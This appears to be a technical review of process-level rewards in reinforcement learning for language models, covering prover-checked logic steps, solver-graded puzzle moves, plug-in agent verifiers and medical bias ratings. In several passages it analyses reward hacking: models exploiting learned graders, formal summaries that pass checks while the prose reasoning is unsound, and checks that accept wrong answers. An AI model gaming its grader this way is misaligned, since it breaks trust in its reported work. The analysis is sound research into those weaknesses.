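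With these loopholes closed, Rahman and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model using only the learned grader's final verdict. It averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for the same model rewarded by checking its answers against the correct ones. A coin-flip reward brought no improvement, so training alone doesn't explain the gain. These results are evidence for learned graders, although two of the benchmarks have only 30 questions each.

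How well a grader found errors didn't predict how useful it was in training. A version that judged steps without writing explanations scored higher on ProcessBench (67.5 against 65.7), but the model trained with it averaged only 44.1%. A test on fixed solutions can't measure how well a grader will work when the model in training is learning to exploit it.

### Giving the prover something to test

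Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediates*, replace the learned grader with a prover. They first had a seven-billion-parameter model write a Lean proof after its prose. Few of the proofs compiled, and those that did often consisted of one all-purpose tactic that had little to do with the prose. Their method, PRoSFI, requires less of the model, which writes down what each step concludes and what it relies on, and leaves the proof to the prover.

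One of their problems has four premises:

- h1: If Hattie stands up for her principles, then she gains community respect.
- h2: If Candy stands up for her principles, then she gains community respect.
- h3: Hattie has moral courage.
- h4: Everyone who has moral courage will stand up for their principles.

The model must decide whether it is true that Hattie does not gain community respect. The prompt gives each premise and each possible answer in logical notation as well as in English. The trained model first reasons in prose, then writes a structured summary, which amounts to this:

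| Step | Relies on | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | h3, h4 | Hattie stands up for her principles |
| Answer: false | h1, s1 | It is not the case that Hattie does not gain community respect |

A program turns each row into a small problem for an automated prover. The prover confirms that h3 and h4 imply s1, and that h1 and s1 imply the answer, so the response earns the full reward. Each step may rely on at most four earlier statements, which stops the model from jumping straight from the premises to the answer in a long problem.

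Now suppose that the model had listed only h3 as the basis for s1. A human reader might let this pass, since courageous people do tend to stand up for their principles. But h3 says nothing about principles, so the prover would reject the step, and the response would earn the second of these rewards:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right and every step passes} \\ 0.3 & \text{if the answer is right but some step fails} \\ 0.1 & \text{if the answer is wrong but the format is valid} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

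The effect on training depends on the rest of the group. If four responses earn 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, the advantages are +1.68, −0.37, −0.37 and −0.95, so a right answer with a flawed step becomes less likely. If no response passes every check and the rewards are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, the flawed right answers get +0.58 each. Training therefore reinforces flawed right answers until the model can produce sound ones, which is consistent with the finding in *FAPO* that such answers help early in training. The reward doesn't locate the error, so one bad step lowers the reward for every token in the response.

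### Sound reasoning and right answers

Chen and colleagues trained the model on 769 problems from ProverQA, a collection of synthetic logic puzzles. They tested it on hard problems from the same collection and on 128 even harder ones that they generated, using a different model to write the background stories. A solution counts as sound if its answer is right and a large language model finds no flaw in the reasoning.

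| Training | Hard, right answer | Hard, sound | Extra hard, right answer | Extra hard, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Full Lean proofs | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
| PRoSFI | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

Before training, the model answered 46.0% of the hard problems correctly and gave sound reasoning on 9.0%. Outcome reward doubled its accuracy, but about three quarters of its correct answers still had flawed reasoning. PRoSFI was about as accurate as outcome reward but produced more than three times as many sound solutions. This result is much clearer than any in the Lean studies above, and it bears directly on the complaint that outcome reward reinforces false steps.

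It is less certain how much of PRoSFI's effect comes from the prover. Its model also had to write a structured summary, and preparing to write it may itself encourage careful reasoning. The outcome-only prompt in the study's appendix also lacks formal premises, although according to the main text it includes them. The study doesn't include a run with PRoSFI's prompt and format but a reward only for the answer, which would separate the prover's effect from those of the prompt and format.

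The soundness figures also depend on the judge. Chen and colleagues checked ten of its verdicts on each method by hand. They agreed with all ten for the outcome-trained model, nine of which reported errors. For PRoSFI, they found the judge slightly too strict. Three solutions were fully correct, two had only minor slips, such as the wrong name for a rule, and five contained invalid deductions. Ten solutions are too few to estimate a rate, but these five show that a solution can pass the prover even when its reasoning is unsound.

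The study offers limited evidence of generalisation. Chen and colleagues trained a separate model on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The training puzzles had three to seven characters. On puzzles with eight, PRoSFI raised soundness from 47.9% to 80.9% and accuracy from 94.3% to 97.4%. The method therefore works on a second kind of puzzle and extends to slightly larger ones. Nobody has shown that a model trained on ProverQA reasons better about knights and knaves, let alone about mathematics or law.

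### The gap between the statement and the prose

The prover checks only the summary, so training does not directly reward agreement between the summary and the prose. A model could argue in prose that Hattie is admirable and that admirable people win respect, write the two valid rows above, and still earn a reward of 1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the formal statements may not cover the whole argument. But they report that a full reward was a much better sign of sound reasoning than a right answer was, so the prose and the summary usually seem to agree.

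Some of the summary also goes unchecked. In the last row of the trained model's response to the Hattie problem, the rule is given as modus ponens, which lets one infer B from A and "if A then B". That yields "Hattie gains community respect", but the conclusion in the row is that it is not the case that Hattie does not gain community respect, which takes a further step. The prover accepts the row because the conclusion follows from the statements listed, regardless of which rule the model names.

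A prover that checks reasoning in logical notation can be stricter than a human reader. One response from an outcome-trained model established that a character called Miracle was not self-centred and concluded that she was selfless. The two descriptions are nearly synonymous in English, but they are separate symbols in logical notation, so the inference fails without a premise connecting them. Rejecting it is right for a logic puzzle. In ordinary reasoning, however, people constantly rely on unstated facts, and a prover would reject many sensible steps until someone supplied those facts.

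ProverQA avoids the hardest part of the problem, translating English into logic, because its generator produces both versions of each puzzle. For a word problem or a contract, a person or a model would have to translate the premises, and the prover would accept any mistranslation as a premise. If h4 were mistranslated as "everyone who stands up for their principles has moral courage", the sound argument about Hattie would fail, and other arguments that the English doesn't support would pass. *Lean4AgenticRL* had such mistakes in its translations of software agents' plans.

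### Are final answers enough in theory?

Jia and colleagues raise a more basic objection to step feedback. They prove that learning from each attempt's total reward is statistically not much harder than learning from separate step rewards. In their setting, the learner has a fixed collection of $n$ attempts at a task with $H$ steps, and each attempt is labeled only with the sum of its step rewards. The learner then finds the step rewards that best fit these totals.

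This works for the same reason that one can often work out prices from enough shopping bills. Suppose the first step is a or b and the second is c or d, and the totals are 2 for a and c, 1 for a and d, 1 for b and c, and 0 for b and d. Then a must be worth one more than b, and c one more than d, although nobody scored a single step. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in estimating how well any strategy would do is at most of the order of

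$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate step rewards, which must include the true ones. $C$ measures coverage: it is the largest factor by which the strategy takes any step more often than the collected attempts do. The important part is that coverage applies to single steps. The data need not contain the best complete attempt, as long as each of its steps appears often enough somewhere.

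Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical advantage of step feedback is probably due to weak algorithms. GRPO is one such algorithm, since it doesn't estimate the value of individual steps.

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) examine how much more data a learner may need when it sees only the total reward for each attempt instead of a reward for each step. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best strategy for a task with $H$ steps, it may need on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ attempts with total rewards, compared with a known minimum on the order of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ with step rewards. The extra factor of $H$ is considered small in theory, but it could mean 20 times as much data for a 20-step solution.

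The result changes when success requires every step to be right, so that the outcome is a product of step rewards instead of a sum. If there are 20 steps, each with one right and one wrong option, random attempts choose the right option at each step half the time, so coverage is excellent. But only about one attempt in a million gets all 20 right. Ren and Xie prove that in such a case a learner needs at least $2^{H-2}$ attempts, about 262,000 here, to guarantee coming within 1/8 of the best strategy on average. With step labels, a single attempt would reveal the right option at every step. A long deduction is more like this case than like a shopping bill, although a model can sometimes reach a right answer through a wrong step.

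Coverage is also much harder to achieve in text. The theorem benefits from different attempts passing through the same states, as two games of chess can reach the same position by different moves. For a language model that writes token by token, the state is everything written so far, so two solutions that differ in one early word can never reach the same state afterward. When they apply their result to a method for learning from preferences, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps essentially becomes coverage of whole solutions, which can be exponentially harder to obtain. Their guarantees also assume data collected in advance, whereas GRPO generates new answers as the model changes.

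*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives conditions under which a model that judges solutions, trained only to predict whether they succeed, must also learn something about their steps. The argument fails if the judge can guess the outcome from superficial features, if training doesn't make its predictions accurate, or if the correctness of the steps only loosely determines the outcome. The outcome-trained model on ProverQA is an example of the last case, since its answers were right 91% of the time but its reasoning was sound 22% of the time.

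Jia and colleagues' theorem applies when the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, so the total reflects the quality of every step. It doesn't cover a check on the final answer alone, which provides no such total. If only right answers are rewarded, the best strategy is whatever produces the most of them. By that standard, PRoSFI's model and the outcome-trained one are less than two points apart on the hard problems in the same figures.

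## Sokoban, Sudoku and Minesweeper: grading each move with a solver

Puzzle games avoid the problem of translating prose, because a board has an exact state and every move has one meaning. A program that can solve the puzzle can also grade each move a model makes. Yuan, Xu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model this way in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, which first appeared in May 2026. The model won far more games than one trained with outcome reward and did slightly better on general reasoning tests. But a workable move can go unrewarded because the solver would have chosen a different one.

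### What each solver rewards

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can't pull them back. The solver looks for the shortest solutions from the current position and rewards any move that lies on one. In this room, `#` is a wall, P the player, B the box and T the target:

```
#######
#P....#
#.B.T.#
#.....#
#######
```

The shortest solution is down, right, right. If the player goes right first, the puzzle can still be solved, but it takes five moves because the player must come back to get behind the box. That first move earns 0, even though it is legal and can be undone.

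In Sudoku, the solver rewards the model for filling a forced cell, where the digits already on the board leave only one possibility. If a cell's row contains 1 to 6 and its column contains 7 and 8, the cell must be 9. An earlier version of the study rewarded any digit that matched the puzzle's unique solution, so a lucky guess counted as much as a deduction. The forced-cell rule comes closer to checking whether the model had grounds for its move.

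In Minesweeper, each revealed cell shows how many of its neighbours hide a mine. The solver considers every arrangement of mines that fits the numbers on show, and calculates

$$P(\text{mine in a cell}) = \frac{\text{arrangements with a mine in that cell}}{\text{all arrangements that fit}}.$$

In Minesweeper, the solver rewards revealing a cell with the lowest probability of having a mine. Suppose a board of 25 cells has five mines, and the only revealed cell is a corner showing 1. One of the corner's three neighbours has a mine, so the probability for each is 1/3. The other four mines are among the remaining 21 cells, so the probability for each of those is 4/21, or about 19%. Revealing any of the 21 earns the reward and revealing a neighbour doesn't, whether or not the cell turns out to have a mine. The reward therefore depends only on what the player could know, whereas an outcome reward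 also depends on luck.

A slightly riskier cell can give a better chance of winning than the safest one, because it may reveal more about the rest of the board. Some guesses are unavoidable. The solver itself wins 78.6% of games.

### Four moves from one position

At each position the model writes four responses, each with its own reasoning and a move. A move that the solver endorses earns +1, any other legal move earns 0, and an invalid one earns −1. Suppose that in the room above, two responses choose down, one chooses right and one doesn't name a legal move. GRPO's usual calculation over the four rewards gives these advantages:

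| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Down | +1 | +0.90 |
| Down | +1 | +0.90 |
| Right | 0 | −0.30 |
| No legal move | −1 | −1.51 |

The invalid response lowers the average, so the detour gets only a mild penalty. If the fourth response had also chosen to move right, both detours would get −1. If three responses chose to move right and one were invalid, each detour would get +0.58, because no response in the group did better.

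Comparing responses to the same position makes the signal less noisy. The earlier version compared moves made at the same turn in 128 different games, so a model could get a positive advantage just because its position was easy.

The game then continues from the best of the four moves. If the model finds a move the solver endorses half the time, at least one of four attempts will succeed at 94% of positions. Over ten moves, training then has about a 52% chance of staying on a route the solver endorses, compared with 0.1% for the model playing alone. The model therefore practises late positions it would otherwise rarely reach, but it gets less practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

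The solver grades only the move, and the reasoning receives the same advantage as the move whether or not the reasoning is sound. Sokoban has only four directions, so a random choice has at least a one-in-four chance of earning +1 while the puzzle is solvable. But a lucky guess earns credit for only one move, rather than for a whole game as it could under an outcome reward.

### Checking a move or copying a solver

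Yuan and colleagues prove that their method is close to imitation. With a reward $V$ of 1 for endorsed moves and 0 for others, the average update at a position is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[V(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)\right],$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability the model gives to move $a$. This is also the update for imitating the model's own moves after discarding those that the solver rejects. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) makes the same connection from the other side, by writing ordinary imitation of an expert's move $a^*$ as a kind of reinforcement learning:

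$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}[a=a^*]}{\pi(a)}\,\nabla\log\pi(a)\right].$$

Here the reward is 1 for matching the expert and 0 otherwise, and dividing by $\pi(a)$ gives extra weight to moves to which the model assigns low probability. Suppose the solver accepts one move, and the model gives it a probability of 0.05. Imitation raises that move's score in proportion to 0.95, while the solver's reward raises it by only about 0.05 on average, before GRPO rescales the rewards. Even with four attempts, the model would propose the move at only 19% of such positions. Imitation therefore teaches rarely tried moves more directly. At a probability of 0.8, the two updates are nearly equal, at 0.20 and 0.16.

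Unlike copying, the solver's reward also accepts every move on a shortest route, not just the one in a recorded solution. It needs no written rationales, which a search program can't supply, so the model is free to develop its own way of reasoning.

The reward is a better check of correctness in some games than in others. In Sudoku and Minesweeper, whether a digit is forced or a cell is the safest is a fact about the board, so a model that agrees with the solver is right. Sokoban's rule tests whether a move is efficient, which is a stricter requirement than solving the puzzle. The earlier version had a similar problem with tic-tac-toe. Every opening move leads to a draw if both sides play perfectly, but the solver accepted only the move with the highest estimated value.

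Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare against the obvious baseline, a model that imitates the solver's moves. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They trained models to imitate 3,981 Sokoban moves found by breadth-first search, which also produces shortest solutions. The models did well on similar puzzles but failed when the instructions renamed the moves, for example to 1 for up and 2 for down.

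Lin and colleagues showed that this happened mostly because the models ignored the instructions. They built a fake version of the game whose instructions specified numbers but which accepted only the original words, and the models succeeded about as often as in the normal game. The move names had never varied in training, so the models had learned to ignore the names given in the instructions. Using random words for the four directions in each training example fixed most of the problem.

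Models trained on bare moves did much worse when boards were larger or had extra boxes, and models that imitated written reasoning handled these harder puzzles much better. Imitating written reasoning with varied instructions matched or surpassed reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. This is good evidence that imitation can generalise in Sokoban, but the experiments didn't compare it with grading each move. The written reasoning also came from a model that had already learned the game through reinforcement learning, so imitation alone didn't discover it.

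*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) moves further towards imitation. It leaves the inner reasoning free but rewards each action for resembling an expert's text. The reward is

$$\frac{2M}{T},$$

with $M$ the number of matching elements and $T$ the combined length of the two texts. If the expert writes "x = 6" and the model writes "x = 5", two of the three elements match, so the false step earns 4/6, or 0.67. This method can work where no solver exists, but it doesn't test whether the step is true.

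### Results in the games

The table gives the percentage of games won. The earlier version used whole games in place of four responses per position.

| Game | Earlier version, outcome reward | Earlier version, solver's grades | Revised version, outcome reward | Revised version, solver's grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | | | 12.2 | 28.4 |
| Sudoku | 48.4 | 56.3 | 29.0 | 80.6 |
| Minesweeper | 3.9 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 32.6 |

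These gains are much larger than those from Lean's step verdicts. The gap in Sudoku is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. In Minesweeper, the model trained on the solver's grades wins nearly eight times as often as the one trained with outcome reward, but less than half as often as the solver itself.

Outcome reward does so badly partly because, as in Ren and Xie's example, a long task may require every step to be right. For a game of this kind with $T$ moves, each right with probability $p$, Yuan and colleagues calculate the average strength of the training signal as

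$$T\,p\,(1-p) \ \text{with graded moves} \qquad\text{and}\qquad T\,p^{T}(1-p) \ \text{with outcome reward.}$$

The earlier version's Sudoku puzzles had 40 blanks. If the model fills each blank correctly 90% of the time, it solves only 1.5% of the puzzles, and outcome reward gives a signal about 60 times weaker than grading each move. GRPO offsets part of this difference by dividing by the standard deviation. The difference would also be smaller in a game where players can recover from mistakes.

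It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the solver's judgments. In Sudoku, the lead over outcome reward grew from 8 points in the earlier version to 52 in the revised one. The four-way comparison and the choice of the best move may account for much of that growth, though the versions also differ in other ways. Outcome-reward training that also restarted from good positions would be a stronger baseline.

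The earlier version also tested step rewards without a solver, estimating the value of each position from 100 quick attempts to finish the game. This method won 34.7% of Sudoku games, compared with 48.4% for outcome reward. The frequent feedback apparently didn't make up for the noise in the estimates.

### Do the games improve other reasoning?

For the revised transfer tests, Yuan and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Base and mixed the games with mathematics training. These are averages over seven general benchmarks:

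| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 29.47 |
| Mathematics | 49.34 |
| Mathematics and games, outcome reward | 51.32 |
| Mathematics and games, solver's grades | 52.75 |

Of the 23.3-point gain over the untrained model, mathematics accounts for 19.9 points, adding the games for 2.0, and using the solvers for 1.4. The study is about using the solvers, which contributes only about 6% of the gain.

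The untrained score also understates what the model knows. It includes 17.01 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, but the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the same model 50.58. That difference alone lowers the seven-test average by 4.8 points. A base model hasn't learned to follow instructions, so it may lose marks for the format of its answers, and some of the apparent gain from mathematics training may be better formatting. This doesn't affect the comparison between the trained models.

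Two other problems do affect it. According to the model card for one of the trained models, nics-efc's *VPR-Qwen3-4B-Base-Math-Mixed*, the results are "not a claim of exactly matched total rollout compute", so the methods may have generated different amounts of text during training. Writing four responses at every position takes a lot of compute, and a model that gets more practice may improve for that reason alone. The reported spreads also cover only repeated tests of one trained model, not repeated training.

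The earlier version provides some support. Its models started from Qwen3-4B, which already reasons at length before answering, and each trained on a single game without mathematics. Solver grades beat outcome reward by 0.95 points after training on tic-tac-toe, 0.99 after Sudoku and 1.14 after Minesweeper. With the revised result, four comparisons show similar leads, so I think a small real benefit is more likely than not, although the three earlier comparisons share a starting model and the same tests.

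After training on Sudoku, the model's average score rose by 1.42 points over the untrained model, but about 70% of that gain came from one set of difficult science questions, where the score rose from 43.1 to 50.2. Yuan and colleagues suggest that eliminating digits resembles eliminating wrong options in a multiple-choice question. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and the same model scored slightly worse on a set of 500 mathematics problems.

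They also tested agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. In the earlier version, the untrained model completed 24.2% of ALFWorld's 134 tasks. After game training, it completed 24.9% to 26.2% with outcome reward and 25.6% to 28.6% with solver grades. For models trained on the same game, solver grades led by at most about three tasks. On WebShop, the untrained model fully satisfied seven of 500 requests (1.4%), and models trained with solver grades satisfied nine to eleven (1.8% to 2.2%). Their WebShop score, which includes partial credit, was 30.4 to 34.3, up from 27.4 before training.

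In the revised version, the model trained on mathematics and all three games completes 16.1% of the ALFWorld tasks and fully satisfies 1.3% of the WebShop requests. Training on games hasn't made the model a competent shopping agent, even if it improved general reasoning.

### When the solver is weak

For tic-tac-toe, the solver estimates the value of each move by simulating games. Yuan and colleagues varied the number of simulations to see how a less reliable solver would affect training. A result of 0 means the model draws on average against a strong opponent.

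| Solver | Result, moving first | Result, moving second | Average of seven general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | −0.31 | −0.35 | 60.92 |
| 100 simulations | −0.48 | −0.52 | 58.48 |
| 1,000 simulations | −0.13 | −0.15 | 61.86 |
| 10,000 simulations | −0.09 | −0.11 | 62.16 |

With 100 simulations per move, training made the model worse at the game and lowered its score on every general benchmark. Two mathematics contests with large spreads in their scores accounted for more than half of the drop in the benchmark average, but the decline in the game itself is clear. The study includes a proof that the error in the update grows at most in proportion to the share of moves the solver misjudges. This keeps the error small when the solver is nearly perfect, but a poor solver can still do harm.

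The experiment also shows how well suited these games are to grading with a solver. Tic-tac-toe is small enough for a program to solve exactly, so a weak solver is avoidable there. Most tasks have no exact solver, and more computing may not make the available solver reliable.

### An expert model in place of the solver

The revised study also applies the method to tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers by talking to them and using software tools. No program can calculate the best reply to a customer, so an expert language model replaces the solver. The researchers give the expert the task's hidden answers and grade the agent against the expert's actions. Another language model checks whether the agent's messages match the expert's.

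This is much closer to imitation than the games are. A polite question that gets the same information in a different order may fail to match the expert's choice, just as a detour does in Sokoban, but here no calculation shows that the expert's choice was better. The judgments about messages also reintroduce the problems of learned graders.

The Minesweeper solver uses only what the player can see. Giving the expert the hidden answers makes it more accurate, but its actions may not be justified by what the agent knows. An expert that already knows which refund is correct might skip a question that the agent needs to ask, and the agent would then earn a reward for acting without enough evidence.

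### Plug-in checks for agents

A program can check small parts of an agent's work without reference to what an expert would do. Xu, Pei and colleagues do this in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, from November 2026. Each kind of task has its own checker, which returns scores for particular steps in a common format, so the same training program can use any of the checkers.

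For questions that require searching several documents, the agent must support its later searches and its answer with a quotation. One of the study's examples asks which 2014 animated film features a song recorded by Leah McFall. The agent finds a sentence saying that the song featured in *The Book of Life*, cites it and gives that title. The checker confirms that the sentence appears in the cited passage and that the quoted title matches the answer. It doesn't test whether the film is animated or whether the sentence answers the question, so an agent could pass both checks with an accurate quotation about the wrong film.

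The other checkers are similarly narrow. The code checker reruns recorded tests and confirms that the results are the same. The image checker confirms that a cropped region comes from the original picture and that the answer matches the agent's stated claim. It does not check whether the agent interpreted the picture correctly.

In mathematics, the program checks numeric equalities. One example asks for the sum of the tenth terms of all whole-number sequences that start at 4, rise by a fixed amount and include 24 and 34. The possible increments are 1, 2, 5 and 10, which gives 4 × 4 + 9 × 18 = 178. A solution that omitted 5 would contain 1 + 2 + 10 = 13 and 4 × 3 + 9 × 13 = 129. Both equalities are true, so the solution would pass every check despite its wrong answer.

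Xu and colleagues used only the outcome reward for the first 50 training updates, then mixed outcome and process rewards, drawing a new random weight for each question. Adding the process reward raised a four-billion-parameter model's average over five benchmarks from 44.95 with outcome reward alone to 48.02, and a nine-billion-parameter model's from 51.36 to 53.66. More than two fifths of the smaller model's gain came from two extra correct answers on a 30-question contest.

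The result on document search is firmer because HotpotQA, the benchmark, has 7,405 test questions. These are the smaller model's scores with different rewards:

| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 46.78 |
| Process only, compared with annotated evidence | 47.27 |
| Outcome only | 57.73 |
| Outcome and a language model's judgments | 58.28 |
| Outcome and plug-in checks | 60.18 |
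| Outcome and comparison with annotated evidence | 61.40 |

Adding the plug-in checks to outcome reward raises the score by 2.45 points, or about 180 more correct answers. That is two thirds of the gain from annotated evidence, without the annotations. The checks also outperform a larger language model acting as judge, but on the image benchmark the judge did slightly better, perhaps because it could assess the meaning of the visual reasoning. All these runs used one random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown. The researchers trained a separate model for each type of task, so the results don't show transfer between types.

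Training with process reward alone barely improved on the untrained model, even though the reward compared the agent's evidence with human annotations. Learning to find the right sentences evidently doesn't teach an agent to give the right answer. This is less of a problem with the game solvers, because a player who always makes a move the solver marks as correct in Sokoban or Sudoku will finish the puzzle.

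Plug-in checks can also affect training when every answer in a group is right. *VeriGate* switches its step grader off in this case. If the checks stay on, GRPO magnifies small differences in score, as it did with the padded solutions in Rahman and colleagues' study. If four correct answers have process scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.9, their advantages are +0.5, +0.5, +0.5 and −1.5, so failing a minor check is penalised as heavily as giving the only wrong answer in a group of four. This may help the agent to polish its work when the check tests something important, but it could also train the agent to put citations or formatting ahead of solving harder problems.

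Similar checks are used for coding agents. *Group Verification-based Policy Optimization for Interactive Coding Agents* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses signals such as failed code executions to improve GRPO's estimate of how much each step contributed. A crash is easy to detect, but like a failed citation check, it reveals only one kind of error.

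## Medical evidence reviews: checking judgments against written rules

No solver can check most professional judgments, but for some of them written rules set out how to get from the facts to a conclusion. Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to make one such judgment, rating the risk of bias in clinical trials. Rewarding its intermediate answers as well as its final ratings produced better ratings than rewarding the final ratings alone. But a program scored the intermediate answers against an answer key written by another language model, so it checked the steps less directly than a solver checks a Sudoku digit.

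### From questions to a rating

A systematic review gathers the trials of a treatment and combines their results. Reviewers also assess each trial's risk of bias, the chance that a flaw in how researchers ran or reported the trial distorted its result. For example, if doctors can choose who gets a new drug, they may give it to healthier patients and make it look better than it is.

Cochrane, which publishes medical evidence reviews, has produced two tools for judging the risk of bias in trials. In the older one, reviewers define the basis of each judgment themselves, according to Cochrane's *Risk of Bias 2 CRG Starter Pack*. In RoB 2, released in 2019, they answer fixed questions, and an algorithm turns the answers into a proposed rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. The first question is whether the sequence that assigned patients to treatments was random. Cochrane's *RoB 2.0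 guidance cribsheet* (2019) lists computer-generated numbers and coin tossing among the methods that count as a yes. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2019) allows reviewers to override the algorithm's rating if they justify doing so.

Pronesti and colleagues wrote their own version, with nine kinds of bias and three or four questions for each. This is their path for randomisation:

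| Question, in order | Answer that ends the path | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper report how patients were randomised? | Not reported | Moderate |
| Was the method random? | Non-random | High |
| Could anyone predict the sequence? | Predictable | Moderate |
| Is an imbalance between the groups at the start likely? | Likely | High |
| | None of these | Low |

One of their examples is a 2015 trial of stem cell transplants for Crohn's disease. According to the reference answers, the paper reports the randomisation, a computer generated the sequence, nobody could predict it, and the groups were balanced, so the rating is low. If the researchers had alternated between treatments as patients arrived, the second answer would have been "non-random" and the rating would have been high.

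A program can apply this path exactly, but an extra flaw can improve a trial's rating. A trial with an unpredictable sequence and unbalanced groups is rated high risk. If the sequence were predictable, the program would stop at the third question and rate the trial moderate risk.

### What the reward compares

The model reads the full trial paper and a list of the steps and permitted answers. For each step it writes the step's name, some free reasoning and a short answer, and it finishes with a rating. The reward is

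$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(w^{\text{name}}_t s^{\text{name}}_t + w^{\text{answer}}_t s^{\text{answer}}_t\right) + r_{\text{final}},$$

where $s^{\text{name}}_t$ shows whether the model took the right step at that point, $s^{\text{answer}}_t$ whether its answer matches the reference, and $r_{\text{final}}$ whether its rating matches the experts'. The weights $w$ are fixed in advance. Although the method is called Verifiable Process Reward Models, no trained model does the scoring.

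Suppose a response names all four steps correctly, gets three of the four answers right and gives the right rating. If every weight is 0.125 and a right rating earns 1, the names earn 0.5, the answers 0.375 and the rating 1, for a total of 1.875. Training uses GRPO, and the free reasoning gets no score of its own, as in ExecVerify.

The published reviews include the experts' ratings but not answers to these particular questions, so Llama 3.1 405B wrote the answers. It was given the paper and the experts' rating and told to produce a reasoning trace that justified the rating. It may therefore have chosen answers because they led to the known rating. For instance, if the experts rated the randomisation as high risk, the reason could be either a non-random method or a likely imbalance, and the rating doesn't show which.

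The experts may not have followed any such path. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists the RoBBR collection, which supplied some of the training ratings, as based on the older Cochrane tool. A reviewer using that tool could have had a reason for a rating that none of the new questions covers.

Two master's students in language processing checked 20 of the reference traces. They found that every trace followed a valid path and that 96.7% of the answers were right, which means two or three errors. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. More than 10% of all the reference traces could still follow invalid paths, and a specialist in trial methods might have found more wrong answers.

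Pronesti and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning on average. If a share $p$ of responses is correct, and correct and incorrect responses earn average rewards of $\mu_c$ and $\mu_i$, the correct ones exceed the overall average by

$$(1-p)(\mu_c-\mu_i).$$

This is positive whenever correct reasoning receives a higher reward than incorrect reasoning. The proof assumes that it does, but this assumption can fail if the answer key contains errors.

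### Results on three sets of trials

Each of the 3,425 training examples pairs a trial paper with one kind of bias. The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for low, moderate and high ratings so that rare ratings count as much as common ones.

| Model | CochraneForest, 1,846 ratings | RoBBR Cochrane, 906 ratings | RoBBR non-Cochrane, 2,489 ratings |
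|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 31.6 | 34.1 | 34.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 49.8 | 51.0 | 44.2 |
| Imitation | 36.9 | 32.4 | 31.9 |
| Outcome reward | 70.2 | 58.0 | 45.1 |
| Step and outcome reward | 76.7 | 58.5 | 47.2 |

("Untrained" here means not trained on this task.) In their abstract, Pronesti and colleagues report F1 scores up to 20% higher than existing models and 6.5% higher than outcome reward. The 6.5% is a gain in percentage points, from 70.2 to 76.7 on CochraneForest, or about 9% in relative terms. They don't show how they calculated the 20%. The best existing model in the table trails theirs by 26.9 points on CochraneForest, and the closest match to 20% is a 20.6-point lead over a model that they trained with a learned step grader.

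The step reward's lead over outcome reward shrank to 0.5 points on RoBBR Cochrane and 2.1 points on RoBBR non-Cochrane. The non-Cochrane set is the best test of transfer because all the training ratings came from Cochrane reviews. Accuracy there rose from 56.8% to 60.7%, or about 97 more correct ratings. The step reward also helped on all three sets when the researchers replaced GRPO with its variant DAPO, raising F1 by 1.7 to 3.5 points. The benefit is therefore probably real, though modest on unfamiliar reviews.

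The CochraneForest result may be inflated. Pronesti and colleagues built their training corpus from CochraneForest and an extension of it, and they don't mention removing the test papers. If test papers remained in the training corpus, the model may have learned their ratings. This would help explain why its accuracy is 87.9% on CochraneForest but 65.2% on RoBBR Cochrane, which also consists of ratings from Cochrane reviews.

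Training on the written reasoning traces raised F1 by about five points on CochraneForest but lowered it by about two on each RoBBR set. Imitation may have done poorly because the answers make up only a few words of each trace, so the model mostly learns to copy the explanation around them. Llama was also given the rating when it wrote those explanations, so they may not show how to weigh unclear evidence. The comparison favours reinforcement learning in one respect, because that model generated 16 responses per question and so used far more computing. It also leaves out imitation followed by rewards, the sequence that worked best in the program-execution studies.

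On CochraneForest, adding a learned step grader to the outcome reward lowered F1 from 70.2 to 56.1 when the grader was a general language model, and to 53.4 when it was a medical one. The study's text describes these graders as improving on outcome reward, but its table contradicts this. The comparison also does not isolate the difference between a program and a learned grader, because the program had the answer key.

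### Which part of the reward matters

Pronesti and colleagues also trained models with parts of the reward removed. These are the F1 scores on CochraneForest:

| Reward for steps | Without outcome reward | With outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 (untrained) | 70.2 |
| Right steps in the right order | 32.3 | 71.8 |
| Right steps and right answers | 35.3 | 76.7 |

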